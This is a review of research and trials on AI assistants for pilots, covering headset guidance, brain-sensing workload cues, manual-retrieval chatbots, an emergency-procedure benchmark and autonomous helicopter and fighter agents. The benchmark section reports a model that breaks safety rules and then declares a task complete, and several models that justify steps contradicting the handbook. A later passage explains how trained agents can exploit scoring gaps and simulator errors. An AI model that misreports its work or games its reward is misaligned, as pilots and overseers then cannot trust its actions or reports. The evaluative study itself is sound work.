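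Lincoln Laboratory moved on to military tasks, including Black Hawk preflight checks, in the June after the cooking tests. Williamson and colleagues report the results of a later formal evaluation by MIT, on which DeAngelus also worked. OCARINA registered 471 correct steps and missed 15. It did much worse with errors, catching 45, missing 26 and reporting 189 that had not happened.

Counting all of these, F1 for errors is about 0.30, far below DARPA's target. The developers reply that the 189 false reports were entries in a debugging log and had no effect on the pilots. If that is true of every one, F1 rises to about 0.78 and OCARINA meets the target. That explanation does not cover the misses. In the test of whether OCARINA could put a pilot back on track, it succeeded fully 54.2% of the time and partly 5.1% of the time, and it failed to detect the error in the other 40.7%. Often this was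 because people who notice a mistake tend to hurry to correct it, and the software lost track of what they had done. The developers later had the simulated cockpit send the state of every screen as well as the button presses, but these figures are from before that change.

At the end of the project, novices who had never flown and experienced pilots tried OCARINA in front of DARPA and military guests. All of them finished the checklist and handled the three emergencies. But nobody attempted the same tasks without guidance, so the demonstration doesn't show how much OCARINA helped. In a separate experiment, 48 people with no flying experience tried 18 combinations of cues and fields of view. They preferred plain arrows in the crowded cockpit, and took longer when the view was as narrow as that of a typical see-through headset.

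### Reading workload from the forehead

Even a correct prompt may not help a pilot who is too busy to take it in. People usually fill in workload questionnaires such as the NASA-TLX after the task, which is too late to help with this. Northrop's researchers therefore used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which estimates brain activity from the oxygen in the blood.

In *AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), sensors on the forehead shine near-infrared light of two wavelengths into the head and measure how much returns. Blood carrying oxygen absorbs the two wavelengths in different proportions from blood that has released it, so two readings are enough to calculate the change in the amount of each. The device takes readings on 18 channels ten times a second. Software corrects for head movements, filters out heartbeat and breathing, and compares the result with a baseline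 recorded while the person did a simple calibration task.

Statistical models then classify the load on each of three mental functions (working memory, attention and perception) as underload, optimal or overload. Underload means the task is using less of the person's capacity than expected, so their mind may wander. Overload means the task demands more capacity than the person has. The classes are relative to the individual, so a checklist that overloads one pilot may bore another.

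These classes may not match the pilot's current workload. The filter removes anything that changes faster than about once every eight seconds, and the software works on ten seconds of data at a time, so the estimate lags behind events. In the ambush over Yemen, most of the pilots' warning time would have passed before the estimate caught up. The signal is also ambiguous. Brain activity rises with workload until the person reaches capacity and then drops, so a falling signal can come from a bored pilot or an overloaded one.

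Sensors also fail, and more than half of the fNIRS data was missing from one session in *HuBar* (Castelo, Rulff and colleagues, 2024), which presents a tool for studying such recordings. The researchers warn that the tool creates "blind reliance on the workload classifiers" because its users see the workload classes but not the raw signal. They add that overload and underload don't always go with worse performance.

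### Records of co-pilots at work

The recordings came from an early stage of OCARINA, when seven people acted as co-pilot in a physical copy of a Black Hawk cockpit. Three had flown before, three were engineers who had worked on the cockpit's software, and one was a computer science professor. (Castelo and colleagues count 47 flights, Williamson and colleagues 28.)

New York University analysed the recordings with software from TIM, an assistant it had built for the same DARPA programme. *Design and Implementation of the Transparent, Interpretable, and Multimodal (TIM)* (McGowan, Rulff and colleagues, 2025) describes how TIM works. A headset sends video, sound, gaze and hand positions to a server, where models identify objects and actions. The software keeps track of where objects are after the user looks away. It then infers which step the user is on and displays short instructions, sometimes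 with an arrow to the object needed.

One engineer flew the same task three times. Between the first and second attempts, the share of errors in one procedure fell from over 70% to zero, but another procedure, around the change from preflight checks to flight, got worse. The fNIRS classes showed a lot of underload on the first attempt, more overload on the second, and mostly optimal workload on the third.

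The engineer appears to settle into the job as the errors decline, but McGowan and colleagues concede that practice alone may explain the change in workload. The engineer also worked with minimal guidance, so we can't tell from the record whether TIM would have helped. The engineer's level of experience is also in doubt, because McGowan and colleagues describe a skilled engineer and fast pilot, whereas Castelo and colleagues describe what appears to be the same person as a novice.

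Another of this engineer's flights shows how the labels can mislead. The engineer made many errors, and the classifier rated attention as mostly in underload, which a trainer might take to mean that the engineer was too relaxed. But the video showed the engineer repeatedly stopping to leaf through the manual. That looks more like being lost than being bored, and the two need different help.

### How AdaptiveCoPilot chooses its cues

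AdaptiveCoPilot, by researchers from Northrop, New York University and elsewhere, uses the workload classes to change the guidance while the pilot works. For example, a pilot setting up a Black Hawk for take-off in virtual reality might pause over a control. The software sends the pilot's three workload classes for the last ten seconds, the current checklist step, recent errors and gaze direction to Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft. The model's instructions include 28 adaptive rules, which Wen and colleagues based on theories of workload and interviews with three aviation experts.

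The model chooses the form of the help and its level of detail. For an overloaded pilot, the rules favour a picture, in this case a ghost hand pointing at the control, with few words or none. An underloaded pilot gets text and often speech, with extra detail to hold their attention. When workload is optimal, the pilot gets a picture and speech. The program displays or plays the result, and the next readings go back to the model.

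Eight licensed pilots tested it, only one of whom flew Black Hawks. Each completed a nine-part preflight checklist under three conditions. In the first, they had a paper checklist and an alarm that sounded when they made an error. In the second, they also got cues whose form the software picked at random. In the third, the language model chose the form of the cues and adjusted the amount of information. In both conditions with cues, a cue appeared if the pilot had not started another action within ten seconds of the last correct one, so the adaptive version had no advantage in timing.

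| Measure | Adaptive cues compared with paper checklist | Adaptive cues compared with random cues |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of optimal working memory | 2.0 times as high | 4.0 times as high |
| Odds of optimal attention | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Odds of optimal perception | 4.1 times as high | 0.66 times as high |
| Number of errors | 1.55 times as many | No reliable difference |
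| Time to finish | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

These ratios come from converting the coefficients that Wen and colleagues report. For example, if a pilot's working memory were optimal half the time with the paper checklist, doubling the odds would raise that to two-thirds of the time.

In the abstract, Wen and colleagues highlight the better workload and claim shorter completion times. But the time difference could easily be due to chance, and the pilots made significantly more errors with the adaptive cues than with the paper checklist. Wen and colleagues suspect complacency, because a pilot who expects the next prompt may stop checking. Williamson and colleagues' summary of the trial describes the error rates as comparable across conditions, which is fair for the random cues but not for the paper checklist.

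The workload gains are weaker evidence than they look. The same classifier steered the cues and scored workload, so the trial couldn't show whether pilots benefited in ways the classifier doesn't measure. The standard errors are also remarkably small for eight people, two of whom had some unusable fNIRS data. This suggests that the analysis treated each of the ten readings a second as independent, although neighbouring readings come from nearly the same ten seconds of signal.

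The language model had trouble too, repeatedly confusing attention with perception and struggling to choose suitable help for either. A newer model might do better, but it would still rely on the same sensors.

### Will a changing display confuse the pilot?

The main objection to interfaces that change by themselves is that pilots need to know where to find things. A change based on a guess about the pilot's brain, which the pilot can't see, could distract them at a critical moment. Wen and colleagues themselves note that unexpected changes may confuse people and that frequent ones may undermine their autonomy.

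They respond partly by limiting what changes. AdaptiveCoPilot adds and removes cues but leaves the instruments alone, and the pilots in the trial kept their paper checklist. OCARINA hides its cues from experts who are doing well. Ye and colleagues limit their display to three levels of transparency because continuous adjustment would make it flicker. For future systems, Wen and colleagues recommend that the software explain when it is uncertain and let pilots set their own preferences.

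In interviews with 13 pilots, including the eight from the trial, some described the switches between picture, sound and text as natural. One worried that pilots who came to rely on the system might panic if it failed. The two Black Hawk experts saw a use for it in training but thought experienced crews would not want it in routine operations.

The random cues provide a rough test of the objection because pilots could not predict them. Pilots made about as many errors with the random cues as with the adaptive ones, and their perception scores were better with the random cues. Unpredictable changes therefore did no obvious extra harm, at least in a calm preflight check. The same result also means that sensing the pilots' workload did little to improve performance.

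The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate had an advantage here, because its pilots could correct its estimate with a button. Correcting a workload estimate is harder, because people are poor judges of their own overload, particularly while it lasts. A simple control for "less help" or "more help" would spare them that judgment and work without a brain sensor.

### The e-Pilot project

The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, NLR, is working with Lockheed Martin on a more ambitious version for military aircraft. The six-year project, e-Pilot, follows a design the partners call "sense, assess and augment". Biometric sensors collect data on the pilot, and models assess the pilot's condition and how well pilot and machine are working together. An AI agent then supports the pilot. The Dutch partners include the research organisation TNO and the companies Elitac Wearables and 2M Engineering.

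Keith Higginbotham, a technical lead at Lockheed, says an e-Pilot should be able to anticipate events and then independently make corrections or act to help the pilot. A wrong workload estimate in AdaptiveCoPilot results in an unhelpful prompt, but if software can act on the estimate, an error could lead to an unwanted intervention in flight. The partners plan demonstrations with single aircraft and with formations, and NLR describes its own work as covering technology readiness levels 3 to 7. So far, the partners have announced aims but no test results.

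### Who sees the data

Assistants of this kind record what pilots look at, what they say, how they move and an estimate of their mental state. Castelo, Rulff and colleagues (2023) describe in *ARGUS* the safeguards for recordings in the tool they built for replaying TIM sessions. An ethics board approved the protocol, and the researchers store code numbers instead of names. They acknowledge that someone could still identify a person by voice or movement patterns.

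With so few participants, identifying someone may not take any special technique. *HuBar* reports that one numbered subject had not flown for 20 years and showed overload on every flight. Only three of the seven participants had been pilots, so their colleagues could probably work out who that was.

The stakes would be higher in a squadron. Trainers told the *HuBar* team that they wanted to identify people who might need more training. Error records are reasonable evidence for that, but workload classifications are less reliable, and a pilot who feared being grounded because of one would have good reason to leave the sensor off.

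## Answering a pilot's questions in an emergency

Headset guidance works once the right procedure has been identified, but in an emergency the crew may have to identify it first. When a warning light comes on, the pilot must work out what has failed and find the right checklist while flying the aircraft. Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere want a language model to do the searching, using retrieval-augmented generation with the aircraft's own manuals as the source.

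### From the warning light to the answer

Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025), in *LeRAAT*, describe an assistant of this kind for a simulated Airbus A320neo. It stays silent until the pilot asks a question or the aircraft raises one of its two main alarms, the master warning and the master caution. In one scenario, an airliner is about to land at Seattle in bad weather when the alarm goes off and two hydraulic pumps fail. The software then goes through five steps:

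1. It collects the fault messages, the flight data and any question from the pilot.
2. It searches the manuals and other aviation documents for the ten passages closest in meaning.
3. It adds the runways and weather at nearby airports.
4. It sends all this to a language model, GPT-4o, with an instruction to be concise.
5. It shows the answer in a small window, where the pilot can type follow-up questions.

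In this case it advised the pilot to land despite weakened brakes and flight controls, because more systems might fail if the flight went on.

A pilot who has misread the problem will ask the wrong question. If one wing tank is emptying faster than the other, the pilot might ask how to balance them by feeding fuel across. If the cause is a leak, doing so could lose fuel from the good tank as well. An assistant that relies only on the pilot's words could therefore answer the question correctly and still do harm. Stanford's version also receives flight data, and in another scenario it pointed out that a fuel imbalance might be a leak.

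The search may return the wrong passage. The best figures come from maintenance manuals, which are also long and full of similar procedures. Jo (2026), in *A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search* (MRO means maintenance, repair and overhaul), ran 49,643 machine-written queries against the index of the Boeing 737's manuals. With a language model re-ranking the results, the right task came first about 79% of the time and in the top five about 92% of the time. Many tasks have nearly the same title, such as "Brake Valve Removal" and "Brake Shuttle Valve Removal". In a separate test with ten technicians, clipped queries like "l2 ceiling pnl remove" also failed, and a pilot in a hurry might well type that way. Sending the model ten passages, as Stanford's assistant does, makes it more likely that the right one is included, but the model must then distinguish it from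 similar ones.

Even with the right passage, the model may invent a detail. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, cites legal research tools that gave invented answers up to 33% of the time, although their vendors had claimed otherwise. The model can also go wrong when a passage is on the right topic but lacks the answer, when two documents disagree, or when it overlooks something in the middle of a long input. In systems that search in several rounds, an invented detail in an early round can misdirect later searches. A cockpit assistant's errors would have the same causes, but the 33% figure is a poor guide to how often they would occur.

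An omitted step is harder to notice than an invented one, because nothing on the screen looks wrong. The instruction to be concise encourages omissions, and so does splitting the manual into passages, since a long checklist may end up in two passages and the search may find only one. Stanford's passages overlap, which reduces this risk. Jo avoids both invented and omitted steps because its language model only reorders the list of tasks and writes no guidance. The technician then opens the certified page, as maintenance rules require anyway. A cockpit assistant could do the same, but the pilot would have to read the page.

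Finally, a correct answer may come too late. Jo's technicians needed 18 seconds on average to find a task and check that it was the right one. That is much faster than the six minutes or more they said they usually took, but it would use more than half of the 30 seconds allowed for the engine failure in the Black Hawk simulation. Aircraft handbooks already account for how little time pilots may have. The one for the Cessna 172S, a common light aircraft, prints the most urgent actions in bold, and pilots must know them by heart. An assistant is more useful for the next steps, such as diagnosing an odd fault or choosing where to land.

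The three professional pilots who tried the Stanford assistant in the simulator liked it most for choosing an airport, and all wanted to talk to it instead of typing. Schlichting and colleagues noticed that pilots who followed its advice resolved the situation sooner than those who did not, but three pilots are too few to show that the advice helped. The researchers did not measure how often the advice was right or how long it took to arrive.

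### Two simulated crashes

In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues report what can happen when the advice is wrong. They had 23 pilots fly a Beech G36, a single-engine light aircraft, in a desktop simulator. The flights began at Telluride, a high airport in the Colorado mountains, on a simulated day so hot that the aircraft could barely climb.

Eleven pilots had a question-answering assistant built on Claude 3 Opus, a language model from 2024. It retrieved information from the aircraft's manuals, airport documents and YouTube videos about flying. Other pilots had LISA, which the researchers had built. LISA read the aircraft's instruments, compared the aircraft's situation with past accidents, and spoke without being asked. The pilots knew they were testing one of two AI systems, but not which one.

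On the first flight, a faulty engine turned at 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650, and the correct response was to abandon the take-off. Every pilot with the question-answering assistant took off and crashed, while 80% of those with LISA avoided crashing. The question-answering assistant could hardly have prevented the crashes, because a pilot who has not noticed a problem has no reason to ask about it.

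The engine worked properly on the second flight, but by then nine of the eleven pilots had stopped using the question-answering assistant. The other two got bad advice about the flaps. The 419-page handbook called for flaps up in these conditions. The assistant recommended extending them slightly, which helps most training aircraft take off but not this one. Both pilots lost control and crashed. Arnold and colleagues point out that the advice matched what most pilots already believed, so it removed a doubt that might have saved them.

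The assistant answered wrongly even though the manual was in its collection, so retrieval does not guarantee a correct answer. Arnold and colleagues do not report which passages the search returned, so either the search or the model may be at fault. They call the two crashes the first of their kind, but seven of the eleven pilots crashed on that flight, and five of those seven had not consulted the assistant. The take-off was already difficult, and the assistant made it worse. Newer models may make this mistake less often.

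Everyone who used LISA survived the second flight, but the comparison was uneven because LISA had the instrument readings and the other assistant did not. The same researchers also designed the scenarios and both assistants. The experiment is better evidence for connecting an assistant to the aircraft than for LISA's particular method. It excluded pilots who refused to fly in such conditions, although refusing would have been sensible in real life.

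### The Learjet trial

The most realistic military trial so far took place in a Learjet 25, a small business jet, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. According to Stanford Report's *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (2026), 24 pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew two scenarios written for the trial, once with an assistant on an iPad and once without. The assistant came from the same Stanford laboratory as the Airbus assistant and also used retrieval-augmented generation, though Stanford has not said whether it was a version of the same software. The researchers wanted to measure how it affected pilots' workload, decisions and ability to diagnose confusing failures. They kept the most dangerous cases, such as one failure setting off another, for a motion simulator on the ground.

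In January 2026 the team was still analysing the results and planned to publish them in a paper. No such paper is known to have appeared, so people outside the team cannot yet tell whether the assistant helped the pilots, hindered them or made no difference. The researchers say they worked extensively to reduce invented answers, but they have not published an error rate.

The order of the flights will matter when the paper comes out, because a pilot who meets the same failure twice will probably do better the second time, with or without help. If each pilot instead flew one scenario with the assistant and a different one without it, one scenario may have been easier. Studies usually address these problems by varying the order of the flights, and which scenario is flown with the assistant, from pilot to pilot. The choice of pilots matters too, because test pilots, who spend their careers investigating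 odd behaviour in aircraft, may ask better questions than a new squadron pilot would and be quicker to doubt an answer.

Capt. Jorge Cervantes, a student on the test team, said the flights showed which information pilots trusted and what follow-up questions they asked under pressure. The team had already used such feedback to build a new version that can talk and has some form of vision, so the paper may describe an assistant that its makers have replaced.

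Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Contract Will Give Military Pilots Access to More AI* (2026) reported that US Special Operations Command awarded Beacon AI a four-year, $50 million contract in April 2026. Beacon's software draws on weather, routes and the pilot's actions to speed up decisions in flight. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *SOCOM awards Beacon AI contract for AI pilot-assistance technology* adds that the work includes planning routes around threats and monitoring the crew's physical condition. Answering pilots' questions is therefore at most part of what the command is buying.

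Civil trials in Europe do not supply the missing evidence. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* describes four flights in May 2025, in which four test pilots handled simulated emergencies in a light aircraft. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes a larger simulator study with 21 commercial pilots, but its results were not yet available.

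The Air Force has also worked on a chatbot for student pilots called "IP GPT" ("IP" stands for instructor pilot). According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Developing AI Chatbot for Student Pilots*, it would use flying manuals to answer students' questions and might later coach them in simulators. This use is less risky because a student on the ground has time to check the answer in the manual.

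### Testing models in an executable cockpit

AeroCopilotBench, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether language models can carry out an emergency procedure from start to finish in a cockpit simulated in software. The program stores each switch position and instrument reading and updates them using rules from the aircraft's handbook. For example, an electrical fire goes out only after the model cuts the power, closes the vents and uses the extinguisher.

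The 73 tasks cover 12 kinds of emergency in two civil light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper Seminole. The model takes the role of the pilot monitoring, the crew member who handles the aircraft's systems while the captain flies. It reads instruments and sets switches until it marks the task finished or reaches a limit of 48 turns.

To succeed, a model must meet every goal of the task without breaking a safety rule. The tasks have 259 such rules in total. Typical ones forbid shutting down the engine that still works or opening the vents during a fire. This is harder than answering questions, because no pilot checks the model's decisions before they take effect.

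Twelve models attempted each task three times. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6% of its runs, and the weakest in 12.3%. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded all three times on 53.4% of the tasks.

Those two percentages together show whether its failures were spread evenly. Suppose every task had the same 0.726 chance of success and each run were independent. The chance of three successes in a row would be 0.726 × 0.726 × 0.726, or about 0.38, so the model should have managed it on about 28 of the 73 tasks. It did so on 39. On the other 34 tasks it succeeded in only 42 of 102 runs, or 41%. The failures therefore cluster in particular tasks, as its results for each emergency confirm:

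| Emergency | Aircraft | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Engine fire in flight | Cessna | 6 of 6 |
| Engine failure in flight | Piper | 35 of 36 |
| Alternator failure | Piper | 14 of 15 |
| Landing without engine power | Cessna | 22 of 24 |
| Engine failure during take-off | Piper | 30 of 33 |
| Engine failure in flight, with restart | Cessna | 22 of 30 |
| Propeller turning too fast | Piper | 4 of 6 |
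| Electrical fire | Cessna | 14 of 30 |
| Landing gear not extending | Piper | 4 of 9 |
| Voltage too high or too low | Cessna | 5 of 12 |
| Engine failure just after take-off | Cessna | 2 of 6 |
| Engine fire in flight | Piper | 1 of 12 |

Because the errors cluster in particular procedures, testers can find those procedures in advance and leave them to the printed checklist. Clustering also limits the benefit of running the model several times and taking the majority answer. This method corrects occasional errors, but if a model gets the Piper's engine fire procedure wrong eleven times out of twelve, the majority answer will usually be wrong too.

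Across all the models, 1,604 of the 2,628 runs failed. In 66.6% of the failures, the model met the benchmark's critical goals but missed at least one other goal. It missed a critical goal in 32.2%, and in the remaining 1.2% it met every goal but broke a safety rule.

More than 1.2% of the failures may have been unsafe, because that share counts only runs in which the model finished the whole task, and a run that missed a goal could also break safety rules. But many failures would not have caused a crash. For example, a model could fail by leaving the cabin heat off after putting out a fire, which an instructor might consider a minor lapse.

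### Why the models failed

DeepSeek's V4 Pro handled one electrical fire in the Cessna especially badly. It switched off the main power but left the standby battery armed, reasoning that this was its normal setting, so the fire kept burning. It checked the warning five more times and found it lit each time, but wrote in its reasoning that the light might need resetting. It then opened the vents and restored the power, breaking safety rules with five switch settings, and declared the task complete.

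The benchmark's developers examined 557 failed runs by four models that reveal their reasoning. Inconsistency was the most common problem, affecting 54.4% of the runs. Typically, the model left out a step it had carried out in another run of the same kind of emergency. In 39.1% of the runs, the model justified doing something that contradicted the handbook.

Some of these reasons would persuade many people. In an engine fire on the Piper, three of the four models closed the cowl flap, which lets cooling air out of the engine compartment, to starve the fire of oxygen, but the handbook says to open it. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max failed this emergency 11 times out of 12 and gave this reason every time it failed. For a voltage fault in the Cessna, all four models left on equipment that the handbook says to switch off. Their stated reason was that a pilot needs it to navigate and communicate.

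Several models used the same plausible but mistaken reasoning in four kinds of emergency: the Cessna's electrical fire and voltage faults, and the Piper's engine fire and overspeeding propeller. GPT-5.6-sol was not among the four models analysed, but it also did poorly on these emergencies, succeeding in 24 of 60 runs compared with 135 of 159 on the rest. Asking a second model would therefore be a poor safeguard, because both may have learned the same general rule that does not apply to the pilot's aircraft.

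Factual knowledge did not reliably predict performance either. Six of the models also took a multiple-choice test of 1,200 aviation questions and scored between 74.4% and 89.2%, but their success rates in the cockpit ranged from 12.3% to 58.9%. One model succeeded more than twice as often in the cockpit as another with about the same test score, so an air force that chose its assistant by test score could easily pick the wrong one.

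### What the benchmark leaves open

The models had no handbook procedures and were instructed to rely on memory. They could look up regulations, weather and performance figures, but not checklists. The scores therefore roughly measure how well a model answers when retrieval finds nothing useful, not how well an assistant like Stanford's would answer.

Giving a model the right checklist page should help most with the cowl flap error and others like it, because the page states the correct setting. It might help less when a model leaves out a step it can evidently produce. Running the same 73 tasks with the right page, the wrong page and no page would show how much the page helps with each kind of error, and whether a model detects that a checklist is for another fault.

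No human pilot took part in the benchmark, so it doesn't show whether a captain would catch a skipped step, or would carry out a wrong one because the assistant sounded sure, as the two pilots at Telluride may have done. It also counts the model's turns and the amount of text it processes, not elapsed time, so a model could score well and still be too slow.

Both aircraft are simpler than a fighter or a military transport, and their handbooks are public, so the models may have been trained on them. Military flight manuals are often restricted, so a model without retrieval would probably know less about a military aircraft than about a Cessna. Reliable search of the manual is therefore more important for military pilots than for private pilots.

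Stronger models have also come out since these 12 were tested, and no results for them are known. None of the 12 came from Anthropic, and Google's only entry was from its faster, lighter Flash series. Newer models may well do better, but a higher average would not be enough to clear them for cockpit use. GPT-5.6-sol had the best average of the 12 but succeeded in only one of its 12 runs of the Piper engine fire, while Google's Flash model succeeded in eight.

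## Letting AI fly the aircraft while the pilot supervises

Most of the assistants described so far advise the pilot, who still flies the aircraft. Some newer systems fly the aircraft themselves so that the pilot can concentrate on other tasks. A helicopter pilot hovering in a strong wind, for example, must constantly make small corrections and has little attention left for the radio or the map. DARPA (2018) quotes Graham Drozeski, who then managed its helicopter automation work, as wanting "the pilot's eyes and mind on the fight rather than holding an altitude".

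A pilot who lets software fly the aircraft still has to monitor it. This is fairly easy when the software is holding a hover, but harder in a fighter, because software can change its commands many times a second, while a person may need a second or more to notice a problem and react. Two jets flying head-on at 550 miles an hour each get about 1,600 feet closer every second. A pilot studying a tactical display at that moment may see a mistake too late to correct it, but watching the software constantly would leave no extra time for tactics.

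### ALIAS and the self-flying Black Hawk

DARPA launched its Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System (ALIAS) in 2014. The programme manager hoped to turn the pilot from "a systems operator to a mission supervisor", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Eyes Greater Cockpit Automation*. According to DARPA's *Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System*, ordinary upgrades to cockpit electronics can cost tens of millions of dollars per aircraft, so the agency wanted a removable kit that would fit many existing aircraft types. The kit was supposed to handle a whole mission, including failures of the aircraft's systems.

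Two companies built versions. Aurora Flight Sciences put a physical robot in the cockpit of a light aircraft. Sikorsky connected its version, MATRIX, directly to the aircraft's control systems, and in January 2017 DARPA chose only Sikorsky to continue, according to The War Zone's *Army Chopper Pilots Fly With Digital Co-Pilot That Could Revolutionize Flight*.

In an October 2018 demonstration, Lt. Col. Carl Ott, an Army test pilot, spent an hour commanding an S-76B, a commercial helicopter, with a tablet and a new type of hand control. He had first used the tablet three days earlier. Ott told the helicopter what to do, and the software planned the path and moved the controls. The helicopter flew low over the terrain, chose landing zones, avoided wires, and took off and landed in confined areas. During one landing, it adjusted its approach to avoid a vehicle. Ott could change the route in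 flight, and Sikorsky had left the ordinary controls in place so that a pilot could take over directly.

The pilot's authority in such a system varies with the task. Ott set the route, so he was in the loop for that decision. He supervised the control movements from on the loop, because no one could approve them one by one.

A Black Hawk fitted with MATRIX flew with nobody aboard in February 2022, according to DARPA's *ALIAS equipped Black Hawk helicopter completes first uninhabited flight* (2022). Two years later DARPA gave Sikorsky $6 million to install the system in an experimental Army Black Hawk with fly-by-wire controls, which send the pilot's commands electronically instead of through mechanical links. The Army received this helicopter, the H-60Mx, in March 2026 and called the technology "a reliable system, ready for formal military evaluation", according to DefenseScoop's *Army receives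 first optionally piloted Black Hawk helicopter* (2026). AVweb's *Army Receives First Optionally Piloted Black Hawk* reports that pilots can control the helicopter from on board or remotely, and that planned tests include difficult environments.

After 12 years, ALIAS has reached about level 7 on the readiness scale. *Sikorsky Completes Integration of MATRIX Autonomy Suite* (ASDNews, 2026) notes that Sikorsky and Army pilots had already tested a similar Black Hawk over hundreds of flight hours. No known published study compares crews flying the same missions with and without the kit. Drozeski said in 2018 that the kit could fly routes and carry out emergency procedures "perfectly", but no published test supports that claim.

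The equipment could be worth having even if it made no difference to tactics. In a press release quoted by The War Zone, Sikorsky's chief pilot said the most common cause of helicopter crashes is flying a working aircraft into the ground. Terrain-following software might prevent some of these crashes.

Such software can also replace the crew. Ryan (2026), in *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance*, describes a cargo version of the older UH-60L that Near Earth Autonomy and its partners are developing under an Army initiative. In Tennessee on 19 November 2026, it followed the terrain at 300 feet and checked rough landing sites for slopes and other hazards. Operators sent it holding commands from more than 45 nautical miles away. The finished aircraft is meant to fly without a crew on board or continuous contact with the ground.

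### How a fighter agent learns

A helicopter can often follow a planned route, but a fighter pilot's next move depends on the opponent's last one, and it is hard to write rules for every case. Developers therefore often train fighter agents by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The training repeats a short cycle:

1. The simulator supplies numbers that describe the situation, such as the jet's speed and height and the opponent's position.
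2. The agent, usually a neural network, converts them into a command, such as a tighter turn.
3. The simulator calculates where both aircraft will be a fraction of a second later and adds or deducts points.
4. After many such steps, the training program adjusts the network so that commands that led to more points become more likely.

Points earned later usually count for less. If r₀, r₁, r₂, … are the points at each step, the agent tries to maximise the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is slightly below 1. With ten steps a second and γ at 0.99, a point earned ten seconds from now is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37 of a point now. If γ is too low, the agent may learn to grab a good position immediately and ignore a missile that arrives later.

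The scoring needs as much care as the simulator. An agent that loses points for being hit but none for wasting fuel might learn to dodge every missile and then not have enough fuel to get home. The pilots over Yemen also worried about this.

Developers can now give AI agents far more practice in simulation. The Swedish manufacturer Saab part-owns a new computing centre with 1,152 Nvidia processors. According to AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026), Saab can simulate a billion one-hour flights there in the time its earlier set-up took to simulate 1,200.

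### Why it may fly differently in the air

Those billion flights all share the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator slightly exaggerates how tightly a jet can turn at low speed, the agent may learn to depend on turns the real jet can't make. Real sensors are noisy and sometimes lose the target, commands take time to reach the control surfaces, and real opponents do things the simulated ones never did. More simulated practice does not fix this and gives the agent more chances to exploit the simulator's errors. Developers can randomly vary the simulated aircraft and sensors so that the agent can't rely on one exact version, but this covers only the differences they have thought of.

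Test teams therefore put limits on the agent. A separate program can check each command against rules, such as a minimum height or distance from other aircraft, and block any that would break them. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) describes HAVE HOLIDAYS, a project in which engineers installed another developer's agent in an Air Force test jet and evaluated rules of this kind. The Air Force has not published how well the rules worked.

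Another precaution is to keep the agent's software separate from the software that keeps the aircraft flyable. Saab's Gripen E fighter is built this way, which also makes it quicker to install a new agent.

The last safeguard is a pilot on board who can take over. Limits on height and distance catch dangerous flying but not bad tactics, so an agent could obey every limit while flying straight towards an enemy's missiles. The limits still have to handle errors that happen too fast for the pilot to correct. But making them stricter could make it harder to escape a missile, since a jet may have to fly close to its limits to do so.

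### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme moved AI fighter agents from simulators to real aircraft. The agents first attracted attention in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16s. In the final, in August 2020, Heron Systems' program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The result measures skill only in simulated dogfights, where a program can be given its opponent's exact position at every moment and a collision does no damage.

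ACE's real flights used the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force has long used for research because it can imitate the handling of other aircraft. On 2 May 2024 an agent flew it at more than 550 miles an hour in pursuit of a crewed jet, with the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, in the front seat, as Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, reported. DARPA (2026) considers that ACE "proved an AI agent could autonomously pilot a fighter jet in a dogfight". That is a claim about flying, not about winning, and no score from the real jet comparable to the 5–0 is public. (ACE also measured pilots' trust in the agent, which a later section covers.)

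### Have Remy: test pilots shape an agent

Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes Have Remy, a project in which students at the Air Force Test Pilot School helped design an AI agent as well as test it. The students chose the task of evading a missile by manoeuvring at the X-62A's permitted limits. They also helped shape the agent's training, in which the company ran billions of simulated missions within hours. They tried the agent in a detailed F-16 simulator, then flew it in the X-62A through more than 100 test points, which are planned checks under set conditions.

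To investigate something the agent had done in flight, engineers recreated it in simulation. They could then correct the agent, test the new version and send it to the aircraft, all within hours.

Pilots can notice faults that don't show up in an agent's score. For example, an agent might evade the missile but finish every escape flying so slowly that a second missile would be hard to avoid. Its score might still be excellent, but a pilot would object, and the engineers could then deduct points for ending up slow. When engineers make such changes within hours, a correction may introduce a new fault that no one has time to find. Lockheed's engineers were also developing software to check whether an agent behaves in the air as it did in simulation, which might catch some of these new faults.

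Lockheed reports a "robust" transfer from simulation to flight, but this is the developer's own account and includes no success rate. Good transfer means only that the jet flew as it had in the simulator. If the simulated missile turns less sharply than a real one, an agent could pass all 100 checks and still be hit. The agent also needs warning that a missile is coming, and getting that warning was the hard part in the ambush over Yemen.

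### Flights in 2025 and 2026

The newer trials vary a great deal in how much their organisers have published.

| Trial | Agent's task | Crew's role | Flights | Published outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur on the Gripen E, May–June 2025 | Combat beyond visual range | Safety pilot ready to take over; agent cues the pilot to fire | 3 | Manoeuvres completed, no score |
| Saab's own agents on the Gripen E, about two years to late 2026 | Combat beyond visual range, assessing and denying an area, assessing damage after attacks | Not described | Not published | Agent controlled the aircraft, no score |
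| X-62A, April 2026 | Intercept a T-38 training jet | Not described | 8 | 27 intercepts completed, number of attempts not published |
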